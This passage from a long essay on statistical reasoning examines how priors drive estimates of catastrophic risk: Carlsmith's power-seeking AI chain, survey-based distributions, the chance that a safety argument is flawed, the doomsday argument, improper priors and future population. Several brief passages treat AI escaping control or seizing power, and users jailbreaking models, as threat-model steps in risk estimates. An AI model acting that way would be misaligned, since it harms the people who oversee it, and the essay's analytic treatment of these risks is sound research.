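Carlsmith lists several ways such a chain can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier claims have come true, and so give the later ones too little probability. The result can also depend on how many steps the argument has, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. Someone who gives every step 50% gets 1.6% from six steps and 12.5% from three. Since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the claims is false, the product is a lower bound on the total risk from power-seeking AI. He added a version with fewer steps as a check,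 but pointed out that a short argument can hide conditions that must all hold.

The choice of steps therefore works like a prior. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related point about a model in which AI destroys humanity only if several protective layers all fail. He argues that someone with no opinion about the layers should give disaster a higher probability than it first seems to deserve, because of how the layers are related. Having "no opinion" can lead to different numbers. If each of four independent layers has an even chance of failing, disaster has a probability of 6%. But someone could instead give equal probability to five outcomes: the first layer to hold is the first, second, third or fourth, or no layer holds. Disaster then has a probability of 20%.

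### Distributions on the steps

In 2022 the health economist Alex Bates replaced the single numbers with distributions in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Bates, who posts online as Froolow, borrowed the approach from Sandberg and colleagues' work on the Fermi paradox. The data came from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. Its six questions were modelled on Carlsmith's, but they assumed that AGI had been invented, set no deadline, and separated AI that escapes control from AI that somebody deliberately uses to cause a catastrophe. Bates then drew one answer at random for each question, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times.

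About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and gave 1.6% as the headline estimate, although multiplying typical answers to the six questions had given 18.7%. The headline estimate was lower because one very low answer makes the whole product small, and a very high answer can't offset it, since no probability exceeds 100%.

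Averaging the same survey in different ways shows that this mechanism, though real, does not explain the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%.

| How the answers are combined | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| respondents' direct answers to the whole question | 23% |
| geometric mean of the odds at each step, then multiplied | 18.7% |
| arithmetic mean at each step, then multiplied | 9.7% |
| arithmetic mean of the 5,000 products | 9.7% |
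| geometric mean of the odds of the 5,000 products | 1.6% |

The third and fourth rows agree because, as with the Drake equation, putting independent distributions on the factors does not change the arithmetic mean. The rest of the drop comes from switching to a geometric mean, which gives great weight to very low values. Removing outliers from the survey raises the 1.6% figure to about 7%, so a few respondents strongly influence it.

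Critics of the essay objected that the geometric mean is the wrong average for this purpose. If a coin toss decides whether a gambler has a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, the overall chance is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. A bet that wins $80 or loses $20 is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 20%, so a gambler who used the geometric mean would turn down a bet worth $5 on average. Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining forecasts, and that the distribution matters more than any average of it.

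Geometric averaging is defensible when several forecasters answer the same question and the aim is to find one good forecast among them. But Bates interpreted the 5,000 products as worlds that humanity might be living in, each with its own level of risk. A decision that has to be made before anyone knows which world is the actual one needs the arithmetic mean, here about 10%. The Fermi paradox is different because Sandberg and colleagues were uncertain about a number of civilisations, and the chance that this number is zero depends on its whole distribution. When the uncertain quantity is itself the probability of a single event, only its mean affects the chance of that event.

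The distribution becomes useful again if people can find out which world they are in. Bates gives the example of a house whose fire risk averages 10% a year but is 50% if a certain bad electrician wired it and 1% otherwise. The owner should find out who did the wiring before buying expensive insurance. For AI, this supports research into the steps that respondents disagreed about most, such as whether people could contain a system that was trying to take power. But the survey may not describe different worlds. A respondent who answers 50% may mean that alignment is equally likely to be very easy or nearly impossible, or may mean something else, and the method treats both answers the same.

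Each step's chance is also drawn independently of the others. If each of two steps is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, the chance that both happen is 25% when those chances vary independently and 41% when they are always high or low together. Bates acknowledges that the assumption of independence makes the method very fragile. Anything that makes AI hard to align might well make it hard to contain, so the true mean is probably higher than the calculated one.

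### The chance that the argument is wrong

Many official safety figures are far lower than any of these. Aircraft designers aim for a probability of catastrophic failure below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes this as a target for the safety argument rather than a measured result. Measuring it would be impractical, because under the uniform prior the estimate would only fall that far after a billion hours, or 114,000 years, of flight without a failure.

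A figure that rests on an argument can be no more reliable than the argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, so that

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total probability of catastrophe is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

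A one-in-a-thousand chance that a scientific argument is flawed is a modest assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a 1999 analysis of whether the collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory could create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth. The analysis put the probability below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, but the argument had about 30 steps. An error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the analysis, which had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though nobody would have been left to observe its destruction. Their corrected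 bound was even lower, at 10⁻¹² a year, so a flaw in an argument does not always mean that the danger was underestimated.

The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), because there are seldom any data for it. It is in effect the prior one would use if the safety argument did not exist. The next table keeps the reported probability of one in a billion and the one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed.

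| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (mean of a uniform prior) | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2.4% (mean of a log-uniform prior, floor 10⁻¹⁸) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

Someone with good independent reasons to think the catastrophe very unlikely can accept the report's figure more or less as it stands, but for someone without such reasons, the figure hardly affects the total probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. A figure that small can only be the probability of disaster assuming the physics is right.

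Ord and colleagues argue that an unnoticed flaw is more likely to have made a estimate close to zero too low than too high, because almost any other value is higher. They recommend relying on more than one argument. In the main safety paper for the Large Hadron Collider, the first argument is that tiny black holes would evaporate. The second is that any that didn't evaporate would be unable to lose their electric charge. The third is that if both of those claims were wrong, such black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments each had a one in a thousand chance of failing and were independent, all three would fail together only once in a billion times. But if there were even a one in 10,000 chance that a shared assumption undermined all three, the combined chance of failure would be at least one in 10,000.

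Carlsmith's estimate is much less exposed to this problem because it is not tiny. If his argument has a 10% chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case could be anything from 1% to 50%, the total lies between 4.6% and 9.5%. The lowest of Bates's products are more exposed. Some were around one in a million, and each depends on the six-step model being right. A 10% chance that the model is wrong, with a 5% risk in that case, would raise one in a million to one in 200.

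### Rare failures of AI systems

Some critics think that even the larger estimates should not be used to make policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* disputes the justification for the specific estimates cited in policy debates, and argues that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies in effect that risk management normally relies on imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' judgement. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, for example, had no large statistical trials either. The disagreement is partly about who should bear the burden of proof, which no choice of prior can settle.

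Researchers studying AI risk have recently tried to make the judgements explicit or replace them with measurements. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which link the conditions for an attack and give each one a probability distribution. Such a network can be built without a history of catastrophes, and its builders must state what would have to be true for one to occur. Where no data exist, though, the distributions are still expert priors, and the result depends on the assumptions behind them.

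Developers can test a language model far more often than anyone can test a reactor, so for some failures they can replace the guessed steps with measured ones. *SCARCE* (2026) builds on subset simulation, which breaks a tiny probability into a product of moderate conditional ones. If a failure has a probability of 10⁻⁹, a billion ordinary tests would produce one on average. But if nine nested intermediate events lead up to it, each with a 10% chance given the one before, a thousand independent samples at each stage would estimate the product to within about 30%. In the older version, experts had to design the intermediate events by hand, which is hard for a failure such as a user tricking a model into breaking its safety rules. SCARCE learns them from data. Subset simulation can still give too low a figure, as Carlsmith's chain can, if some failures happen without passing through the intermediate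 events.

Such a method is also difficult to check in the range where it would be most useful. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which aims to measure the rates of extremely rare failures, notes that the reference values for some earlier work came from ordinary sampling. Nobody had therefore verified those results deep in the tail, where the events of interest lie. A measured rate also applies only to the inputs that the testers assumed. SCARCE estimates how often a model will break its rules when a given fraction of its users are trying to make it do so. If the model breaks its rules only for those users, a tenfold error in the assumed fraction causes a tenfold error in the estimated rate.

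## The number of humans who will ever live, and whether improper priors are legitimate

Roughly 117 billion people have been born so far. The number who will ever live, N, could be only slightly larger if humanity dies out this century, or 10²⁴ or more if people settle other star systems. The doomsday argument tries to estimate N from one observation, a living person's place in the order of births. Its best-known Bayesian form uses the improper prior 1/N, so philosophers and statisticians also use the argument to debate whether such priors are legitimate.

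### A birth rank as a random draw

Let r be the birth rank of someone alive today, about 117 billion. Suppose this person treats r as a random draw from all the ranks between 1 and N. The likelihood of r is then 1/N for any N of at least r, and zero for any smaller N. Multiplying by the prior 1/N gives a posterior proportional to 1/N². The constant that makes it sum to one is r, so

p(N | r) = r/N² for N ≥ r, and P(N > x | r) = r/x.

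N therefore has an even chance of being below 2r, or 234 billion, and a 95% chance of being below 20r, or about 2.3 trillion. At 130 million births a year, humanity would reach 234 billion in 900 years and 2.3 trillion in about 17,000. The posterior density is highest at N = r, which, as *The Noonday Argument* (2021) notes, makes the very end of history our most probable position.

The shift towards small totals does not require a 1/N prior. Olum's *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* compares just two possible totals, 200 billion people and 200 trillion. Any particular rank is a thousand times more probable under the smaller total. Someone who initially gave the smaller total a 1% probability would raise it to 91%.

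J. Richard Gott's version estimates how long something will last. If we observe it at a random moment of its existence, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95% of its lifetime. In that case, its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For a species 200,000 years old, Gott calculated a range of 5,100 to 7.8 million more years. Critics pointed out that he had left out the prior, and he later supplied one proportional to 1/T, where T is the total lifetime. This prior gives the same interval.

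Gott also applied the rule to births. Starting from 70 billion past births, he concluded that at most 2.7 trillion more were likely, which would take 19,000 years at current rates. The upper limit on humanity's future is therefore 400 times higher if the random draw is from years rather than births.

Olum doubts that anyone believes the 1/T prior. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, eight years after its construction, and used his rule to predict how long it would last. He suggested an upper limit of 10^5,000,000 years to make the prior proper. With that limit, a newly built wall would have a one in a million chance of lasting between one and 100,000 years.

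Gott's predictions for Broadway shows nevertheless did well, and Olum used two decades of records to find out why. A long-running show is more likely to be on stage when somebody looks, which cancels the 1/T likelihood. But among runs longer than about 100 days, the density of lifetimes falls roughly as T^(−1.7), close to the T^(−2) that Gott ended up with, so his two mistakes nearly offset each other for shows that had been open a long time. For a show that had been open four days, Gott's rule gives a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days, but the records give 78%.

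### A birth rank as a lower limit

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Radford Neal rejects the random draw and instead conditions on the existence of someone with one's exact memories, the rule mentioned in the discussion of abiogenesis. Those memories include the birth rank r, so such a person can exist only if N is at least r. That person is no less likely to exist if human history continues for a million years afterwards, so the likelihood is the same for every N from r upwards.

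With a log-uniform prior up to 10²⁴, the chance that N falls in a given range is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude the range spans. There are 12.9 orders of magnitude between 117 billion and 10²⁴, and 1.3 between 117 billion and 2.3 trillion. The chance that N is below 2.3 trillion is therefore 10%, compared with 95% when the rank is a random draw. The table gives this chance for three priors, all with an upper limit of 10²⁴.

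| Prior on N | Rank is a random draw | Rank is only a lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| uniform | 10% | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1/N (log-uniform) | 95% | 10% |
| 1/N² (uniform in 1/N) | 99.8% | 95% |

Treating the rank as a random draw has the same effect as multiplying the prior by 1/N, so each figure in the last column also appears one row higher in the column to its left. Two people can therefore both arrive at the 95% with different priors and different interpretations of the evidence.

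The upper limit matters in only some of these cells. With a random draw and a 1/N prior, lowering the upper limit from 10²⁴ to 10¹⁵ leaves the result at 95%. If the rank is only a lower limit, the 10% rises to 33% with an upper limit of 10¹⁵ and falls to 1.5% with an upper limit of 10¹⁰⁰.

Brewer and colleagues argue for keeping the random draw. They hold that a person's evidence includes the fact that she is this observer and not one of the others, which has a probability of 1/N. They accept the odd consequence that if a calamity left a single survivor who knew she was the last human, the same factor would give her a reason to think that few people had lived before her. They answer that she would know far more about the past than we know about the future, and that this knowledge would easily outweigh the factor. They describe the factor's effect as mild, but for someone with a log-uniform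 prior and no other evidence, it is the difference between 10% and 95%.

The random draw also requires a decision about whom to count. Someone could use her rank within the genus *Homo* instead of *Homo sapiens*. Brewer and colleagues regard both analyses as valid, but for different totals, each with its own lower limit. Counting the whole genus gives her a larger rank and so a larger predicted total for the genus.

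### Weighting worlds by their observers

Olum accepts the random draw but also multiplies the prior probability of each history by its number of observers, because a history with more people offers more chances to exist. This is the self-indication assumption. The factor of N cancels the 1/N likelihood of having birth rank r, which leaves the original prior with totals below r ruled out. In Olum's example, the 1% chance of a total of 200 billion stays at 1%. *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* similarly distinguishes the probability that a long history occurs from the probability of finding oneself in it.

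Olum defends the weighting with a coin toss. On heads, an experimenter puts ten people in numbered rooms, and on tails a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. If the experimenter drew people at random from a large pool, you were 100 times more likely to take part on tails, which exactly offsets the evidence from your room number, so the probability of heads is one half. If the experimenter was always going to include you, the probability of heads is 99%. Olum thinks real life resembles the random draw, since nobody's existence was guaranteed. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds the arguments for the assumption either flawed or inconclusive.

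The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects that observer weighting also justifies implausible conclusions. Suppose physicists plan an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a universe with a trillion times as many observers. A "presumptuous philosopher" could tell them to cancel it, because observer weighting makes the larger universe a trillion times more probable. Olum largely accepts this, but suggests that a theory might deserve a lower prior in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. The experiment would then still be needed. But applying the same penalty to the length of human history would restore the factor of 1/N, and with it the doomsday argument.

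*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) objects that a 1/N prior is proper only if it is cut off at some maximum N, and that the resulting prior is too informative for the data to have much influence. Weighting each N by its number of observers turns a 1/N prior cut off at 10²⁴ into a uniform one. A person would then be 90% sure, before looking at her birth rank, that more than 10²³ people will ever live.

### The case for improper priors

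The 95% figure came from a prior with an infinite total. Jeffreys and Jaynes considered this unavoidable for someone with no idea of the scale. If infinitely many orders of magnitude each have the same weight, the total cannot be finite. *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* (Wallstrom, 2007) explains that the same is true of ignorance about location. Someone whose beliefs would be the same after any shift along an endless line cannot express them as a proper distribution.

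The usual defence is that an improper prior is shorthand for a proper one with very distant limits. The doomsday calculation is a good example. With an upper limit of U, the chance that N exceeds 20r is

(0.05 − r/U)/(1 − r/U).

This is 3.9% if U is 10¹³, 4.99% if it is 10¹⁵, and almost exactly 5% for any higher limit. Anyone who is sure the limit is at least 10¹⁵ can ignore it. Jeffreys justified his use of improper priors this way, noting that cutting off a prior makes a negligible difference when the data are far from both ends. Many statisticians therefore accept an improper prior as long as it gives a proper posterior.

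### When the posterior is improper too

If the birth rank is only a lower limit, this condition fails. The posterior is proportional to 1/N for all N above r, which still sums to infinity. Raising U does not give a limiting distribution either, because the chance that N is below 2.3 trillion keeps falling towards zero. The same thing happened with the rate of abiogenesis and the yearly chance of AGI.

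Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2018), in *Statistics with improper posteriors*, defend even these results. One of their examples is the 1/λ prior on the rate of an event that has not yet happened, the same prior that gave no forecast for AGI. They argue that its improper posterior still records the evidence correctly and that later data can make it proper. They base this on a theory Alfréd Rényi published in 1955, which treats an improper distribution as a collection of conditional probabilities, one for each region over which the distribution has a finite total. For the number of humans, N, the collection includes a 33% chance that N is below 2.3 trillion given that it is below 10¹⁵, and a 10% chance given that it is below 10²⁴.

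These statements are consistent with one another, and anyone who has an upper limit can use them. A forecaster who wants a single unconditional probability still has to supply the limit, so Rényi's theory justifies the use of the posterior without making it more informative. Taraldsen and colleagues themselves consider it a mistake to treat an improper prior as a representation of ignorance.

The statistician Dennis Lindley based a 1965 textbook on Rényi's theory. According to *Improper posteriors are not improper* (2017), he withdrew his support in 1973, when Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek published a problem that can arise even when every posterior is proper.

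### The marginalisation paradox

Suppose two types of component fail at constant rates, and an engineer times one of each with a clock whose unit is unknown. The first has a mean lifetime of 1/(θφ) and the second 1/φ, so θ is the ratio of the second mean to the first. The engineer has a proper prior π(θ) on this ratio. She knows nothing about the clock, so she gives φ a uniform prior from zero to infinity.

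She observes lifetimes x and y. Averaging over φ gives her a posterior for θ proportional to

π(θ)·θ/(θ + z)³, where z = y/x.

Only the ratio z of the two lifetimes appears in it. A colleague who knows z but neither lifetime should apparently reach the same answer. The density of z is θ/(θ + z)², whatever φ is, so his posterior is proportional to

π(θ)·θ/(θ + z)².

The two posteriors differ, although both people have the same prior on θ and both posteriors depend on the data only through z. If their prior makes θ equally likely to be 1 or 10, and z is 5, she gives a 39% chance that θ is 10 and he gives 62%. A proper prior on φ cannot produce this conflict.

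Jaynes thought the paradox had done enormous damage to scientific inference, and he blamed the paradox on a failure to notice that the two probabilities depend on different prior information. In *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), he defines a paradox as "simply an error out of control" and insists on calculating with finite quantities first and taking limits last. Stone, Dawid and Zidek reply in *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?* that they should have called it an inconsistency, since nobody can reconcile the two answers. They also offer to bet against the engineer's posterior in a long series of simulated trials.

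Wallstrom found that the two sides agree on more than they realised. Both regard an improper prior as a limit of proper ones, but they mean different limits. Jaynes held the data fixed while widening the prior, which gives the engineer's answer in the limit. Stone asked whether that answer is close to the one from a proper prior, for the data that the proper prior would lead one to expect. A prior spread evenly over failure rates up to some enormous maximum puts nearly all its probability on enormous rates, which imply tiny lifetimes. For lifetimes that short, the maximum still affects the answer. Raising it shortens the expected lifetimes in proportion, so the approximation never improves.

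Stone's test seems the better one, because a prior that makes the actual data almost impossible is not worth approximating. It also helps separate safe improper priors from unsafe ones. If the engineer uses 1/φ instead of a uniform prior, the exponent in her posterior drops from 3 to 2 and the conflict disappears. Wallstrom reports that simple location and scale problems generally pass Stone's test with the appropriate invariant prior, while many problems with several related unknowns appear to fail it.

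If a birth rank is treated as a random draw from all N humans who will ever live, the doomsday argument is a simple scale problem, so its 1/N prior avoids the marginalisation paradox. Under a log-uniform prior on N from 1 to 10²⁴, a birth rank has only about a 2.5% chance of falling within a factor of ten of the upper limit, where the limit would noticeably affect the result. The paradox therefore gives no reason to reject the doomsday conclusion.

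### A constant that does not cancel

The weight of an improper prior can be written as c/N, where c is any positive number. The constant c cancels in the doomsday calculation, but not when only one of two competing hypotheses has an improper prior.

Suppose somebody has a theory that humanity will end after exactly 2r births, or 234 billion. The theory gives the rank r a probability of 1/(2r). The alternative is that N is unknown, with a prior of c/N, and it gives r a probability of

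∫ (1/N)(c/N) dN = c/r,

with the integral running from r to infinity. The Bayes factor in favour of the theory is 1/(2c), which could be anything. A proper log-uniform prior from 1 to 10²⁴ sets c at 1/55, so the factor is 28. Raising the upper limit to 10⁴⁸ doubles it to 55, and removing the limit makes it infinite. The precise theory can thus gain as much support as one likes, with no new data, because its rival has become vaguer.

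Fixing c at 1 does not solve the problem, because the meaning of 1 depends on the unit. Taraldsen and colleagues show this by testing whether a quantity measured with normally distributed error is exactly zero. They give zero a weight of 1 and every other value a density of 1. If the standard error is one metre and the reading is two metres, the formula gives a 5% chance that the true value is zero. If the same measurement is expressed in millimetres, the formula gives 0.005%.

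A defender of improper priors can respond by using them only to estimate a quantity within one model, never to compare models. This rule is workable, but it excludes many of the questions people want to ask about humanity's future. For example, asking whether a particular catastrophe will soon end humanity requires comparing hypotheses.

### Giving up countable additivity

Another defence changes the rules of probability. The standard theory requires countable additivity, which means that the probabilities in an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them is true. This rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, because the tickets' probabilities must add up to one, but the total is zero if each ticket has probability zero and infinite if each has the same positive probability. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti thought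 such a lottery conceivable. He required additivity only for finite numbers of possibilities, so each ticket can have probability zero even though some ticket is certain to win. An improper prior can then be read as a genuine probability distribution that is only finitely additive.

For the doomsday case, this reading gives the improper posterior a definite meaning. If the birth rank is only a lower limit on N, then N exceeds any given finite number with probability one. This forecast is as extreme as the doomsday argument's and rests on no more evidence.

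The lecture slides *Remarks on Improper “Ignorance” Priors* describe a problem with improper priors. Suppose two machines produce faults at random, the first at a rate θ with a proper prior, and the second at a rate λθ, where λ has a uniform prior from zero to infinity. In the slides' example, the probability that the first machine produces exactly two faults is 3/16. After somebody counts the second machine's faults, the probability is 1/8, whatever the count. A person with these beliefs knows in advance that counting will lower the probability to 1/8, yet still holds it at 3/16. In the standard theory, the probability before the count is always an average of the probabilities one might hold after it, so this gap can't arise.

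Jaynes attributed these failures of averaging to careless work with infinite sets. If i and j are two whole numbers drawn "at random" from all of them, then for any given i there are infinitely many larger values of j, so j seems certain to be larger. Starting from a given j, i seems certain to be larger. Jaynes replaced the infinite set with a finite grid in which i runs up to M and j up to some other limit. The chance that j is larger then depends only on the ratio of the two limits, which is lost if the sets are infinite from the start. The chance is about one half if the limits are equal and about 95% if the limit for j is ten times the limit for i. By the same standard, though, Jaynes could not have accepted a 1/N prior with bare survival as the evidence, because its result depends on U however large U becomes.

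### Norton's neutral support

*Cosmic Confusions* (Norton 2010) argues that the problem is more basic than the choice between proper and improper priors, because no probability distribution can express a complete lack of evidence. A low probability for a claim means a high probability for its negation, so it can only represent evidence against the claim. Yet a prior spread over many possibilities gives each of them a low probability, even when there is no evidence for or against any of them.

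Norton illustrates the danger with a physical parameter that has infinitely many possible values. A Bayesian has to choose a prior, and happens to give the 135th value a probability of 0.00095 and the 136th a probability of 0.00005. Evidence then rules out every value except these two. The Bayesian is now 95% sure of the 135th, purely because of an arbitrary choice made before there was any evidence.

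In Norton's alternative, every claim that the evidence leaves completely open has the same degree of support, which he calls I. He derives this from the requirements that neutrality should not depend on how a quantity is described, and that a neutral claim and its negation should have the same support. Under the first requirement, if the evidence is neutral about both a constant h and its square, then the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 1 to 4 must have equal support, although one contains the other. Each requirement conflicts with additivity.

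This blocks the conclusion of the doomsday argument, because learning that a process has already lasted t years rules out earlier end dates and leaves all later ones with the same support, I. Norton blames the usual result on the likelihood 1/T for a lifetime of T years. This likelihood is supposed to express only that no moment within the lifetime is special, but because probabilities must add up to one, it gives each moment less probability when the lifetime is longer.

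He also claims that the Bayesian analysis fails by its own standards. The posterior for T should not depend on whether one measures in days or years, and he says this forces it to be proportional to 1/T, which is improper. This is wrong because Gott's posterior, t/T², also keeps its form when a change of unit multiplies t and T by the same factor, and it is proper.

Norton's argument from the choice of clock is stronger. Observers might be spread evenly over years, births, or some other measure, and nobody knows which. If the state of evidence should look the same however future times are relabelled, every finite interval after the present must have the same support. The gap between Gott's 7.8 million years and 19,000 years shows how much the estimate depends on this choice.

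Norton's logic is of almost no use to someone who has to plan, because it gives a total between 117 and 118 billion exactly the same support as a total between 118 billion and 10²⁴. Probably no one is so completely neutral about N. Olum, for example, thinks a sensible distribution has two peaks, because humanity may destroy itself fairly soon but could last a very long time if it spreads through the galaxy. Norton admits that he knows of no full theory that covers both neutral evidence and evidence for or against a claim.

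### Sets of priors

Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, agrees with Norton that a single distribution cannot express ignorance, but keeps Bayes' rule. He represents a person's beliefs by a set of proper priors, each updated in the ordinary way. The person believes only what is true under every distribution in the set, and ignorance is represented by the differences between them. The academic reviewer who criticised Davidson's forecast of AGI wanted something similar.

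For the doomsday argument, Benétreau-Dupin proposes a set of priors on N, the total number of humans who will ever live, proportional to 1/N^γ for every γ above 1. He treats the birth rank r as a random draw, so each posterior is proportional to 1/N^(γ+1) and has a 95% upper limit of r·20^(1/γ). This limit approaches 20r as γ approaches 1, whereas he says that it grows without bound and that the set therefore makes no prediction. The limit does grow without bound if the rank is treated only as a lower limit on N, because the formula is then r·20^(1/(γ−1)).

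| γ | 95% limit on N, random draw | 95% limit on N, lower limit only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 320 billion | 520 billion |
| 2 | 520 billion | 2.3 trillion |
| 1.5 | 860 billion | 47 trillion |
| 1.1 | 1.8 trillion | 10²⁴ |
| 1.01 | 2.3 trillion | 10¹⁴¹ |

With the random draw, every prior in the set he wrote down implies that N, the number of humans who will ever live, is probably below 2.3 trillion. This makes the doomsday conclusion stronger, since it no longer depends on one prior.

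A larger set of priors can rescue the idea. Benétreau-Dupin says he has no reason to exclude any prior that decreases steadily towards zero, and some of these are nearly flat up to an enormous value M before they fall. A uniform prior up to M gives a 95% limit of r·(M/r)^0.95, which grows without bound as M increases. If the set includes such priors, the probability that N is below 2.3 trillion ranges from almost 0 to almost 1, so the set gives no prediction. Whether the doomsday argument succeeds therefore depends on which priors are in the set.

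Norton's most serious objection to sets of priors is that people who use them are imitating a non-additive logic with additive probabilities instead of looking for that logic directly. He has also objected that ignorance means holding none of the possible beliefs, whereas a set represents holding all of them. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, replies to the first objection that statisticians already use such sets successfully, and to the second that the person believes only what the priors in the set have in common. He concedes a more practical criticism, that learning is impossible with a large enough set. The set of all possible priors includes some that no realistic amount of evidence would shift, so a person who starts with it is as undecided after the evidence as before. He therefore recommends "near-ignorance", a wide set that excludes those priors.

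For the safety system that handled 1,000 demands without a failure, a beta prior with parameters v and w gives a chance of failure on the next demand of v/(v + w + 1000). If the set contains every beta prior, this chance can still be anything between 0 and 1, because v can be as large as one likes. If the set contains only the priors for which v + w = 2, the chance could be anything between 0 and 1 before the test, but is at most 0.2% afterwards. That limit depends on the choice of 2, and would be 2% if v + w were set to 20.

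A person who acts on a set of priors also needs a rule for choosing when the priors disagree. The most cautious rule prefers an option only if its lowest expected value across the set is higher than the alternative's highest. Benétreau-Dupin admits that this rule is too coarse for most decisions.

It is hard to find a set of priors for the number of humans that avoids the doomsday conclusion but still lets us learn much about the future. Updating any of the priors 1/N^γ on the birth rank leads to the doomsday conclusion. The larger set avoids it, but under that set even a long run of survival tells us almost nothing about the future. If humanity reached ten trillion births, smaller totals would be ruled out under every prior in the set, but the highest 95% limit across the set would still be infinite.

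## Future population and extreme losses: averages decided by the tail

To decide how much to spend on preventing human extinction, a charity that counts every life equally needs the average number of future people across all possible futures, rather than the typical number. Under a wide prior, that average depends almost entirely on the futures with the most people.

Suppose the number of people still to come has a log-uniform prior from 10¹¹ to 10²⁴. The median is about 3 × 10¹⁷. The mean of a log-uniform prior from A to B is

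(B − A)/ln(B/A),

which here is about 3 × 10²², or 100,000 times the median. As with the component's time to failure, the top order of magnitude supplies 90% of the mean, although here it has only a thirteenth of the probability.

| Range of the prior | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ to 10²⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10²² |
| 10¹¹ to 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴ | 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10²² |

Raising the upper limit by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the median by about 30 and the mean by about 800. As before, raising the lower limit barely changes the mean.

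### Published estimates of future lives

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, puts the expected number of future lives at about 10³⁰. If humanity never leaves the Earth, the estimate is at least 10¹⁴, based on 11 billion lives per century for a million years. The larger figure depends on how far people might spread and on whether some of them will be digital minds running on computers.

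| Scenario | Biological lives | With digital people |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| all reachable galaxies | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

The expected number of future lives is found by multiplying the number of lives in each scenario by its probability and adding the results. A one in a million chance of the last scenario adds 10⁴⁸ lives to this total. The total can be as low as 10³⁰ only if that scenario has a probability below 10⁻²⁴, yet Newberry argues that it would be overconfident to dismiss either intergalactic settlement or digital people.

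Newberry also describes a very sceptical reader, who gives the Solar System scenario a probability of 1 in 10,000, rules out anything larger, and expects digital people to get a trillionth of humanity's resources. Newberry reports 10²⁸ expected lives for this reader, but the listed inputs give only about 10²³. Even that is a billion times the number of lives the reader thinks almost certain, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 in 10,000 chance of the Solar System scenario.

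The doomsday argument seems to undermine such figures. Newberry replies, among other things, that the argument implies a Pareto distribution for the total population, whose mean is infinite. This is true but does little to defend the figures, because each order of magnitude in the population adds the same small amount to the mean. The mean is about 12 trillion people with an upper limit of 10⁵⁴, and only 24 trillion with a limit of 10¹⁰⁰.

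### A million dollars for health or for survival

A large expected future matters to a donor only if the donor can affect it. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future mostly determine what we ought to do. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* tests this view by comparing $1 million spent on public health work that gives people 10,000 extra years of healthy life with $1 million spent on research to reduce the risk of human extinction.

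The value of the research depends first on p, the amount by which it raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Tarsney assumes that humanity could raise that chance by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for the whole thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this figure far too pessimistic but uses it to make the test hard.

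The second important input is r, the yearly rate of events that would cancel the benefit. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the money saved, or another civilisation could have arisen to replace a lost one. The chance that the benefit lasts for t years is e^(−rt). If people stay on Earth and produce value v each year, the research is worth about

p·v/r,

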